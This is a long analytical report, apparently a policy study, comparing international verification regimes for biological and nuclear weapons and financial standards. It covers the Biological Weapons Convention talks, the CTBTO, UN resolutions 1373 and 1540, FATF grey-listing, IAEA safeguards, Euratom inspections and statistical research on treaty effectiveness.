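The dispute had lasted 13 years, although it concerned a mass outbreak in a large city. Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors, starting with the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. British and American teams visited several institutes in the early 1990s, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to them. Routine inspections of declared sites might have missed the programme, as they missed Iraq's nuclear work, but they would at least have given outsiders a reason to enter Biopreparat's buildings.

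### The failure of the 2001 protocol

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have created an inspectorate. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories and plants, received visits to some of them, and accepted investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks have never resumed in that form.

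Mahley thought the inspections were too weak to catch a cheat but intrusive enough to expose secrets. These objections can both be true, for the reason Coe and Vaynman give. The equipment that makes vaccines can also produce a biological weapon, and inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the difference might learn a company's production methods or a country's defences against germ attack. UNSCOM's experience in Iraq supports the first objection, because its inspectors had far wider powers and still took years to expose the biological programme.

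The United States had secrets of its own to protect. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the country had built a small germ plant from commercial parts and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said the projects were defensive and therefore legal. They may have been right, but foreign governments had no neutral body they could ask to check.

The same gap became a problem for the United States in 2022, when Russia accused it of running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. A consultative meeting of the convention's members reached no agreed conclusion. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained. The accusation was poorly supported, but no inspector had examined it when the Council rejected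 the proposal.

### The working group of 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty and included compliance and verification among its seven topics. The group decides by consensus. Delegates received the first collated draft of its report in August 2025, and after the December session they began marking text as formally or informally agreed, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

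The agreed share of the text rose from about 60 to 75 per cent during the February 2026 session. Members still disagreed over whether all verification measures must be legally binding or some could be voluntary (CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026)). By the end of the August session they had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, including almost all of the passage on verification, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

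The talks are further from producing a verification system than these figures suggest. The disputed passage only lists what future discussions of verification might cover, and adopting it would not create any inspectors. Delegations may also withdraw their agreement to any part if the whole report fails. The unsettled parts include the role of consensus in later work, which matters because a consensus rule would let any state block a verification measure.

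CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have objected in recent sessions. The United States also questioned the references to legally binding measures in August, and India wanted any arrangement to treat all members equally. The draft pairs a scientific advisory body with one for international assistance, and delegates have reordered paragraphs so that the two match. Help for poorer countries is part of the bargain, as it is at the IAEA.

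The group is due to hold its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates already wonder whether the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, might offer a better forum.

### How far the comparison goes

The CTBTO's limited role made the 2026 dispute more precise. Washington and independent seismologists could discuss the same minute and the same recordings, whereas the argument over Sverdlovsk went on for years without an agreed account of how the victims had caught anthrax. But although the CTBTO supplied neutral facts, it could not determine whether the accusation against China was true.

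The CTBTO's good reputation has also faced few serious challenges. North Korea was proud of its explosions and had no reason to dispute the network's reports. In 2026 the staff declined to say what had caused the signals, so neither Beijing nor Washington had to accept an unwelcome finding. Governments might trust the CTBTO less if it reported strong evidence of a test that a major power denied.

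The weapons differ as much as the mandates. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in neighbouring countries, but a vessel growing anthrax gives off nothing that a foreign sensor can detect. A biological agency limited to remote monitoring would have had almost nothing to report about Biopreparat. Verification is difficult, which is one reason the convention has no inspectors and its members cannot settle accusations.

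Trust in the CTBTO may also come more from its openness with data than from its narrow mandate. All 188 signatories can obtain the network's recordings, and scientists such as Kitov can reanalyse them. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission also had a narrow mandate at Douma, but outsiders could not repeat its work in the same way, and its report met much fiercer opposition.

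## Rules made above smaller states: does acceptance depend on limits?

The treaties on nuclear tests and biological weapons bind only the states that join them, but other international rules apply to states that had no part in writing them. Diplomats often assume that smaller states will tolerate such rules only if the rule-maker's powers are limited. A "smaller" state here is one that cannot block or rewrite a rule, so even India counts as one when dealing with the Security Council, where it has no permanent seat.

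A government can accept a rule to different degrees. It may submit a report, pass the law it promised, or enforce that law. Enforcement is usually the most expensive of these and the hardest for outsiders to measure.

### The Security Council as lawmaker

On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council adopted resolution 1373. It ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' money and deny them refuge. The Council had previously imposed duties in response to particular conflicts, but those in resolution 1373 applied everywhere and had no end date. Many of them came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified. In *The Security Council as World Legislature*, Talmon (2005) quotes Costa Rica's representative as saying that the Council had legislated for the rest of the world for the first time in history.

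In April 2004 the Council again made rules for all states. Resolution 1540 requires them to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors, and to control related materials and exports. This time the Council first held an open debate, in which dozens of governments spoke. India objected that lawmaking by the Council could upset its balance with the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, feared that other governments might use the resolution to justify force. Britain's representative replied that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. Pakistan then voted in favour, and the resolution passed unanimously.

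The Council also set up the UN 1540 Committee, made up of its own members, to follow progress. The committee reads national reports, arranges help for governments that ask for it, and visits countries that invite it. It cannot investigate or punish a state. It works alongside the Council's committee on al-Qaida sanctions but, unlike that committee, cannot add people and groups to a sanctions list. The Council thus made a very broad rule but gave the committee a very narrow mandate on access and consequences.

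The Council "called upon" states to report by 28 October 2004, according to the UN 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting*. In UN usage that phrase is weaker than "decides", which creates a binding duty. By March 2022, more than 17 years after the deadline, 185 states had sent a first report and eight had not, the Committee told the Council. Only 35 had submitted voluntary plans for carrying out the resolution, and that number had not grown since the previous briefing. The Committee (2023) wrote that full implementation "remains a long-term task".

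These figures measure paperwork better than security, because a state with strict export controls may see no need for a plan, and another may write a plan but never act on it. Still, the figures fit the idea that a weak committee makes it easy for states to accept a rule and also to neglect it.

The committee created by Resolution 1373 also could not impose sanctions, yet every UN member sent it at least one report within a few years. The two committees had similar limits, so something else must explain the difference, most likely that few governments in late 2001 wanted the United States to think they were soft on terrorism.

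Some governments also found resolution 1373 useful. *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions*, an article critical of the Council's lawmaking, reports that it played a substantial role in India's debate over anti-terrorism laws. The government got its Prevention of Terrorism Act passed in 2002 despite strong domestic opposition, and a new government repealed it two years later. A state may therefore comply with an outside rule because the rule helps its leaders win an argument at home.

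### A list with no legal force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has even less legal authority than the Council's committees. The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other governments founded it to combat money laundering, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026). It has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions (countries and self-governing territories) have committed to its standards, mostly through regional bodies. No treaty obliges them to. Teams of experts visit each country roughly once a decade and rate both its laws and how well those laws work.

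The FATF publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Countries on the grey list have promised to fix theirs under an agreed plan. The black list consists of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF asks other states to take countermeasures against the first two, such as restricting the branches of their banks, and to examine dealings with Myanmar more closely. It does not ask for extra checks on grey-listed countries, and it tells banks not to cut off whole classes of customers, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA.

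A bank that handles money from a listed country has to spend more on checks and runs a greater risk of a fine, so it may take its business elsewhere. The country's government then changes its laws to win the business back. Morse (2019) calls this mechanism market enforcement in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*. Some proposals for AI standards would rely on trade in a similar way.

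Morse found that listing by the FATF significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. The Security Council had already ordered every state to pass such laws through Resolution 1373, but its order alone was evidently not enough.

### How much does a listing cost?

Estimates of the financial damage vary widely. Morse found that money flowing into banks fell by about 15 per cent. Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied quarterly data on 89 mainly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 in an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, and estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country was on the grey list. Direct investment, share and bond purchases, and other flows such as bank loans all declined. Inflows often recovered within a few quarters, which suggests that investors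 at first overreacted.

Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of what banks had already learned during the evaluation, and found a smaller fall, of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. The fall was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade. Countries that left the list regained only 40 to 70 per cent of what they had lost, probably because banks are slower to rebuild relationships than to end them.

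Other researchers have found little or no effect. Kida and Paetzold cite Kudrle's study of 38 tax havens, which found that listing made no consistent difference to bank flows. Morse's estimate is also fragile, because gaps in the data meant it covered only ten listed countries. With all 47 included, the fall is about 3 per cent and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Banks have other sources of information, including competing lists and companies that sell risk profiles of individual customers, so they may not need the FATF's list.

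The evidence best supports a modest, uneven loss from blacklisting, and the larger estimates deserve caution. But governments that believe a listing will be ruinous will change their laws even if the average loss is small. One official told the political scientist J. C. Sharman that the prospect of a blacklisting concentrated minds like a gun to the head. Finance ministries hire consultants to prepare for evaluations.

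### Laws that fit badly

Sharman argues that developing countries adopted rules on money laundering mainly because of outside power, competition for business and imitation. He found little sign of these countries studying the rules and concluding that the benefits would exceed the costs. A small island with few banks had to set up much the same system as a major financial centre. Al-Jarani, in *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford To) Win*, notes that the rules on terrorist financing were based heavily on laws designed to fight drug cartels and organised crime, which poorer states may have neither the staff nor the need to apply in full.

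In October 2026 the FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that evaluators had rated 84 per cent of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. One might expect such results from laws adopted under pressure, but the figure does not separate unwillingness from poverty, and a government that fully supports the rules may still have no trained investigators. In either case, near-universal commitment to a standard can coexist with very little practical effect.

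The FATF has responded by changing which countries it lists. Under the criteria in FATF (2024), it gives priority to its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with financial sectors worth more than $10 billion. It will review one of the least developed countries only if its members agree that the country poses a significant risk, and may then allow two years of observation before taking further action. The FATF expected this to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round of evaluations. In October 2026 it also agreed to introduce assessments tailored to such countries (The Tribune, *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*, 2026).

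These changes respond to a real complaint. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) reports that more than half of the countries on the grey list in early 2025 were in sub-Saharan Africa, although Bulgaria, Croatia and Monaco had recently joined the list. The FATF has also begun inviting a few non-members to its meetings as guests, including Kenya, Jamaica and Nigeria (FATF, 2025). This gives the guests a voice, but most states that follow the standards still have no seat of their own.

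### Small quantities protocols

At the IAEA, by contrast, a smaller state can refuse a change to its own inspection terms. In the 1970s the Agency began offering small quantities protocols to countries with little nuclear material and no nuclear plants. A country could hold up to ten tonnes of natural uranium and still qualify, even though the Agency considers that amount enough, after processing, for one bomb. The original protocol suspended most ordinary safeguards procedures, including routine inspections and the duty to send an opening inventory of nuclear material, so the Agency had no good way to check whether a country still qualified.

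In September 2005 the Board of Governors closed this gap for new protocols. The revised text restores the opening inventory and the Agency's right to inspect, and requires a country to report a planned nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. A country that already has such a plant, or has decided to build one, cannot use the protocol.

The Board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one. Each protocol is part of an agreement between the Agency and one state, so changing it requires an exchange of letters with that state and sometimes a vote in its parliament. About 30 states still had the old text when Grossi wrote to them in 2020, and fewer than 20 did by mid-2025.

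As with the Additional Protocol, these numbers are weak evidence that smaller states will accept broader access, because most of these countries have almost nothing to inspect. The delays are equally hard to interpret, because a foreign ministry with only a few lawyers may leave an IAEA letter unanswered for years without objecting to it.

Saudi Arabia is a more revealing case because it had nuclear ambitions. It obtained the old text in June 2005, three months before the Board's decision, although Western governments had asked it to accept more inspection. It kept that text for years while building a research reactor, and gave it up only at the end of 2024, when it was preparing to use the reactor. The limits evidently mattered to Saudi Arabia because it expected to have something to inspect. It could keep them because the Agency needed its consent and could offer little in return.

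### Inspectors with direct authority

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, shows that states will sometimes accept much more. Six countries founded it in 1957, the same year the IAEA opened, and it now has 27 members. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and deal directly with the companies that run nuclear plants. They have a right of access to all places, data and people connected with the material under safeguards. If a company or government refuses access, the Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice for an order or, in urgent cases, issue the order itself.

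The Commission can also punish companies by warning them, withdrawing financial help, taking away their nuclear material or putting them under outside management for up to four months. In 1990 it put a fuel plant at Lingen, in West Germany, under outside management after the plant shipped enriched uranium to the United States by mistake. The company sued, and the Court upheld the penalty. Euratom also formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil programmes, a weaker form of the international ownership that American consultants proposed in 1946.

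Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands agreed to all this, although they were far smaller than France and West Germany. They had reasons that a typical IAEA member would not have. Each sent ministers to the Council that makes Euratom's rules and a judge to the court that settles its disputes. Euratom's inspectors enter French civil plants as well as Dutch ones. Members also gained access to American nuclear fuel and technology under a 1958 agreement that let Euratom's inspectors do the checking instead of American ones.

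Euratom's powers have limits too. They do not cover material meant for defence, which mattered to France, and inspectors check only whether companies use material as declared, whatever that use is. Still, Euratom has the broadest permanent mandate that any group of states has given to nuclear inspectors, both in the access they get and in the consequences for violations.

Euratom's members without nuclear weapons negotiated limits on IAEA inspections when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West German industry in particular worried that inspectors from outside Western Europe would steal commercial secrets. In a 1973 agreement, the IAEA agreed to rely on Euratom's own inspections as far as possible and to check Euratom's findings. The governments accepted intrusive inspectors from Euratom, which they helped to run, but bargained to restrain less powerful inspectors from the IAEA, which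 they did not help to run.

Later members provide weaker evidence. A country that joined the European Union also had to accept Euratom, and refusing it would have meant giving up the single market. Poland's and Malta's acceptance of the inspectors is therefore little evidence of what either country thought of them.

### Limits, pressure or a share in the rules

The table compares the four arrangements.

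| Arrangement | Consent needed | Main limits | Cost of refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolutions 1373 and 1540 | None beyond UN membership | Committees cannot investigate or punish | Breach of the UN Charter; diplomatic pressure | 185 of 193 states had reported under 1540 by 2022; implementation incomplete |
| FATF | None in law | Standards not binding; lists only advise | Possible loss of foreign capital | Over 200 jurisdictions committed; 84% of outcomes in least developed countries rated low |
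| Revised small quantities protocol | Each state's | Light reporting, few inspections | Very little | 86 states had it by mid-2025; fewer than 20 kept the old text |
| Euratom | One treaty, then binding | No defence material | Court orders; penalties on companies | Routine inspection since around 1960; penalties rare |

Limited powers explain some of this record. Pakistan voted for resolution 1540 after an assurance that the resolution did not authorise force, and Saudi Arabia kept the old protocol for as long as it could. Acceptance depends most on limits when a state can refuse with few consequences and has something it would rather not show.

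The claim that acceptance depends on limits does not hold as a general rule. Euratom's members accepted wide powers, and most states adopt the FATF's standards because they fear the financial consequences of refusing. The FATF's formal mandate is limited, since it can only publish its opinion. Its list has no legal force, but a government may still fear the effect on the country's banks. The formal limit may even make matters worse, because a country can argue with the FATF about its rating but has nobody to appeal to when a foreign bank closes an account.

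Pressure seems to be effective at producing laws and reports. It is less clear that it can produce enforcement, which takes money and trained staff as well as willingness. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern financial pressure and do not show that listing reduces money laundering.

The most promising explanation for why members accepted Euratom is that they helped make its rules, especially given their resistance to the IAEA. This cannot be the only reason, since they were also wealthy neighbours who were building a common market and mostly belonged to the same military alliance. No comparable group of poorer or mutually hostile states has tried anything similar. Having a vote does not guarantee acceptance either. In the OPCW's dispute over attribution, every member had a vote, and the losing side still rejected the result.

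### Who escapes the strictest checks

Many smaller states object more to the unequal application of the rules than to their breadth. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only members without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive safeguards. The five recognised nuclear powers let the IAEA inspect some civil plants under voluntary agreements and can withdraw plants from inspection. They also hold the permanent seats on the Security Council, so they could write resolutions 1373 and 1540 and can veto any attempt to enforce those resolutions against them. Powerful states also defeated the proposal for compulsory reviews of nuclear safety.

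This is hard to reconcile with sovereign equality, the principle that every state has the same legal standing. The IAEA Statute promises it to all members. Poorer countries have invoked that promise over money as well as inspections. Hibbs notes their complaint that most of the Agency's technical assistance goes to states that are already moderately developed.

There are serious reasons for nuclear inspections to focus on states without nuclear weapons. Safeguards exist to show that a state is not making nuclear weapons, and inspectors cannot show that about a state that openly has them. Sending more inspectors to American or Chinese power plants would use up a tight budget and reveal little about either country's arsenal. Safeguards often benefit the inspected state's neighbours most, and many of those neighbours are small. States without nuclear weapons also agreed to this unequal treatment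 when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The reply leaves some objections unanswered. Inspections take up companies' time and may expose trade secrets, and in the 1960s West Germany and Japan feared that their nuclear industries would bear these burdens while American and British competitors did not. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their own civil plants to the IAEA, largely to address this complaint. In effect, they accepted that the unequal burden was a legitimate grievance, even if inspecting those plants added little to security. Consent also does little to justify the Council's resolutions or the FATF's standards, because most states had no chance to vote on them.

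The FATF's treatment of the United States is a useful test. In 2024 the FATF raised the country's rating for transparency about who owns companies from "non-compliant" to "largely compliant", according to its *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024). But an interim rule in March 2025 exempted American companies from reporting their owners, and in August 2026 the Treasury made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already submitted, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for US Companies* (2026).

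The FATF's new evaluation, based on a visit in March 2026 (FATF, 2026), criticised the exemption and the lack of comprehensive rules for lawyers, accountants and estate agents. ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that the evaluation put the United States under enhanced follow-up, with three years to fix the main problems. The country also scored well on nine of the 11 measures of effectiveness and met or largely met 30 of the 40 recommendations. A small state with those results would probably have stayed off the grey list too.

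The FATF has grey-listed American allies, such as Turkey and the Philippines, as well as Washington's opponents. These examples weaken the charge that it chooses countries for political reasons, but they cannot rule it out. RUSI's *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order* argues that those who publish such lists still need to work harder to keep politics out of them.

The deeper inequality is in the consequences of a bad report. A bank can stop dealing with Papua New Guinea, which joined the grey list in February 2026, but it can hardly stop dealing in dollars, so even impartial evaluators would have far more influence over small economies than over the United States. Sharman and two colleagues posed as customers and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up anonymous companies. Firms in small tax havens, which had faced the most pressure to comply, were much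 more likely to demand proof of identity than firms in the United States and other rich countries, some of which had written the rule.

Unequal treatment can also lead states to limit inspectors' access. Egypt has long linked the Additional Protocol, which would let the IAEA visit more places, to Israel's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further safeguards obligations until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. These objections may be partly excuses, since Brazil also wants to protect the design of its centrifuges and its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine. No one has offered either country a more equal system, so it is impossible to tell whether they would accept the same inspections under one.

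## Statistical studies and surveys across many organisations

Most of the case histories, including Euratom's, have more than one possible explanation. Political scientists try to tell these explanations apart by comparing dozens of organisations or countries. Few of the organisations they have studied inspect weapons, so many of their results apply to inspection bodies only by analogy.

### Freedom on paper and in practice

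According to delegation theory, an organisation's staff may pursue their own aims if member states do not control them. Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) tested this on 53 organisations, most of which work on aid, development, health, education or the environment. It measured performance by five donor governments' ratings of how well the organisations achieved their goals, controlled costs and responded to the people they deal with. The governments largely agreed with one another, and their ratings resembled the results of surveys in developing countries, which reduces the worry that donors simply gave higher ratings to organisations they favoured.

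Lall scored each organisation's autonomy twice, first on its written rules and then on what happens in practice, according to the organisations' heads and accounts. Both scores use the same six points, which include whether staff propose policies and draft the budget, whether the governing body needs unanimity, and how much money comes from sources other than governments.

The two scores were weakly related, and only autonomy in practice predicted performance. An organisation's average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.11 higher for each additional point of autonomy in practice. It was 0.02 higher for each additional point of autonomy on paper, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

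Under the constitution of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the director-general is supposed to propose policy and members can decide most matters by majority vote. In practice, committees of government delegates make the main proposals, and members decide almost everything by consensus. Donors rated the organisation among the worst of 50, and rated the World Food Programme, which has a similar membership, purpose and number of staff, among the best.

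According to Lall, staff gain practical freedom by forming alliances with outside groups and by doing technical work that governments cannot easily check. The CTBTO fits this account because most of its members rely on the staff to interpret the sensor data. In *Making International Institutions Work* (2023), Lall extends the data to 54 institutions and compares seven food and health bodies in detail.

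The main statistical weakness is that governments may give more autonomy to organisations that already perform well. Lall tried to rule this out by using only the part of autonomy that technical complexity predicts. This method works only if technical complexity has no direct effect on performance, which, as Lall accepts, nobody can verify.

The measures are also poorly suited to inspectorates. A donor cannot count deterred violators the way it can count vaccinated children. Lall's index also treats private income as a source of autonomy, but an inspectorate funded by a reactor company would be less credible when it reported on that company's customers. The results suggest that inspectors should have autonomy, but they do not show how broad their mandate should be.

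### Narrow subjects and large memberships

How broad a mandate states will accept may depend on how much they have in common. *A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) contrasts general-purpose organisations with task-specific ones. A general-purpose organisation, such as the European Union, handles many subjects under an open-ended agreement and relies on its members sharing some sense of community. A task-specific organisation handles one well-defined problem, so it can include any state the problem affects, even if its members agree on little else.

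Hooghe and colleagues predict that most organisations will be either small and close-knit or large and diverse. One new member can change a small community a great deal but makes little difference to a large, diverse one. They tested their theory on 76 organisations between 1950 and 2010, and report that an organisation's basic set-up rarely changes and strongly affects its authority over its members.

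Most inspection bodies are task-specific, which helps explain how Iran and the United States can belong to the same nuclear agency. Euratom's inspectors have much stronger powers, but they work within a smaller and closer group of states. The study supports giving an inspection body a narrow subject if the aim is to include nearly every country. It provides much less guidance on what access inspectors should have or what judgements they should make, because an inspectorate that could enter any building in search of chemical weapons would still have a narrow subject.

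### When organisations take on new work

An organisation's work can change while its treaty stays the same. *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu, 2026) tracked such changes using 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024. Liu labelled 3,106 of the advertisements by subject and trained a language model to classify the rest.

Liu then looked at how organisations changed after an event that made AI or climate more prominent. To estimate the general trend for comparison, Liu used organisations that work on unrelated subjects, such as an African bureau for animal resources. Liu treated the member with the largest economy as an organisation's leading state, and used that state's speeches to the UN General Assembly as a sign of whether it had become more interested in the issue. For the 2016 American election, Liu compared organisations led by the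 United States with those led by other countries.

| Event | Organisations | Change in the issue's share of work (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | Leading state more interested in AI | +23.7 |
| Paris climate talks, 2015 | Leading state more interested in climate | +27.5 |
| Donald Trump's election, 2016 | US-led development bodies | −26.1 (climate) |
| Donald Trump's election, 2016 | All US-led bodies | −8.6 (climate; not significant) |

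Organisations whose leading state showed no new interest did not expand significantly. Liu concludes that senior staff anticipate what the leading state wants and move into that area without waiting for instructions. In data on 90 organisations, larger donations reserved for climate work did not lead to more climate work the following year, which suggests that governments were not buying the expansion.

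The AI result should be treated with caution. Few advertisements mentioned AI, so Liu combined it with telecommunications, and telecommunications probably accounts for most of the increase. The United States, China and Indonesia all mentioned AI in their speeches, but Liu classified them as not giving priority to governing it through international organisations. Liu explains this classification, but it determines how the study treats every organisation those countries lead.

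About 60 per cent of the work described in the IAEA's advertisements concerned energy, and much of the rest concerned health, the environment, research and agriculture. Liu's data have no category for verification, so they cannot show whether the Agency's other work detracted from its inspections.

Such a trade-off did occur at the International Monetary Fund. *Global Governance Unbound?* (2024) analyses 3,571 papers by the Fund's staff from 2004 to 2018 and finds that research expanded moderately into subjects such as climate change and gender equality, while research on the Fund's core subjects declined. An inspectorate that took on new subjects without more money could face the same problem. The risk may be smaller, though, because safeguards agreements require inspectors to do certain work, while the Fund's researchers have considerable freedom to choose their topics.

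### Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrain its members?

Research on nuclear weapons is closer to inspection, although it compares countries instead of organisations. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu listed 13 statistical studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

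In their own 2016 study, Fuhrmann and Lupu matched pairs of countries in particular years. The countries in each pair had similar characteristics, including their estimated likelihood of ratifying the treaty, but only one had joined. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that members had a 1.14 per cent probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 per cent for non-members.

Matching can remove only differences that researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb will try to hide that intention. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that anyone can fully separate the treaty's effect from governments' reasons for joining.

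Even if the estimate is right, it measures the combined effect of the whole treaty, including the promise not to acquire weapons, the inspections and the pressure that may follow a violation. It cannot show how much the inspections contribute, or what wider access for inspectors would add.

Some historical evidence suggests that the treaty restrains its members. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea left three years before its first test, which suggests that membership was an obstacle, but one that a determined government could remove. Inspections can also fail, as when the IAEA largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

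### Does nuclear assistance lead to weapons?

The IAEA both assists countries with nuclear technology and inspects them, and its assistance may make its inspectors' job harder. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that countries receiving the Agency's technical cooperation on the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

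The desire for a bomb may come before the assistance, because a government that already wants one has a reason to ask for training. Countries that disagree with the United States receive more assistance when they sit on the IAEA Board or after they make significant nuclear concessions, so some of it may go to countries that already worried other governments.

Other research suggests that there is no simple link between civil nuclear technology and weapons. Hymans (2011) argues that international cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. According to a summary by the Belfer Center, Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. Such programmes gave countries more technical skill, but also made their weapons work easier for foreign intelligence services to discover and gave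 them more to lose from sanctions. Miller's finding is only indirect evidence against Brown and Kaplow, since a country can run a power reactor without IAEA help with enrichment.

Two papers also give reasons to distrust statistical models of proliferation in general. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell 2016) tests whether the usual explanations survive changes to the models and can predict cases left out of the data. Most performed poorly, though this doesn't prove that they are false. *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (Kaplow 2024) questions the common assumption that the causes of proliferation were the same in 2010 as in 1945. Nuclear technology, for example, has become easier to obtain.

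This evidence justifies special care with fuel-cycle assistance, but not an end to helping hospitals with radiotherapy. It is too weak to show that combining promotion with inspection spreads weapons.

### Scoring arms control treaties

In April 2026 about 60 professionals, researchers and students spent two days analysing arms control data from Sweden's Uppsala University. One team, Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines six features:

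- the number of checks
- the depth of access
- the independence of the inspectors
- whether inspections happen automatically
- provisions on states' own monitoring, such as by satellite
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

The team gave the number of checks and the depth of access the most weight. These are some of the results.

| Agreement | Who inspects | Score |
|---|---|---|
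| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | The parties | 58.7 |
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | The parties | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | The parties | 53.7 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | IAEA | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | The parties | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | The parties | 17.4 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher for verification on average, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores of the American-Soviet treaties to political symmetry, since each side had the same incentive and ability to demand strict checks. They find that multilateral agreements have weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous. The Iran deal scores well for a multilateral agreement, but almost all its inspections applied to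 one country.

The scores are too crude to rank mandates. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scores higher than the Antarctic Treaty, which lets its main members inspect any station on the continent at any time. Different weights would change the order. The scores also describe what a treaty provides for, not whether it detected or deterred violations.

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, classified 99 verification arrangements in the same agreements by who carries them out. The parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 arrangements in bilateral treaties and in about half of those in multilateral treaties, where international bodies carry out the rest. International bodies carry out only 21 per cent of all the arrangements, but nine of the 13 that deal with challenges to a state's compliance.

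Chennery and colleagues infer that institutional credibility matters when relations are hostile. This is plausible, because an accused government may prefer international inspectors to its accuser's. But they counted arrangements in treaties, not inspections carried out. Governments may trust an international body enough to give it a power but still be unwilling to use that power, as with the OPCW's challenge inspections.

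### Confidence among citizens and elites

Surveys measure beliefs more directly. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations*, ran a survey experiment in four countries on economic, security and climate bodies. They varied what respondents read about an organisation's procedures and results, and found that both affected how legitimate people thought it was. In later work with Soetkin Verhaegen, they found that elites, such as politicians, officials and business leaders, had more confidence in international organisations than the general public did. That work covered six organisations, including the UN, the International Monetary Fund and the World Health Organization, but no weapons inspectorate.

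The findings suggest that an inspection body needs fair procedures as well as accurate results. But people can have confidence in an organisation without believing a particular report. Someone may admire the OPCW, for example, and still doubt its account of Douma. The audience also matters, since only a few dozen governments vote on a referral. A more direct test would be to show officials the same accusation and vary how many sites the inspectors had entered, whether they had used foreign intelligence and whether they named a culprit.

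### Why simple comparisons mislead

Governments choose which treaties to join, and they often choose which countries will face the strictest inspections. Countries under strict inspection may therefore already differ from others before inspections begin. This selection problem can make a mandate look more or less effective than it is.

A simple comparison of states with and without the Additional Protocol could mislead, because states with nothing to hide have less reason to refuse it. Suppose that 20 out of 100 countries want nuclear weapons and that each of the 20 has a 10 per cent chance of starting a programme in a given year, while the other 80 never start one. If 75 of the uninterested countries and five of the interested ones join a treaty that has no effect, members will start programmes at a rate of about 0.6 per cent a year, compared with 7.5 per cent for non-members. The treaty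 will appear to have cut the risk by more than nine-tenths.

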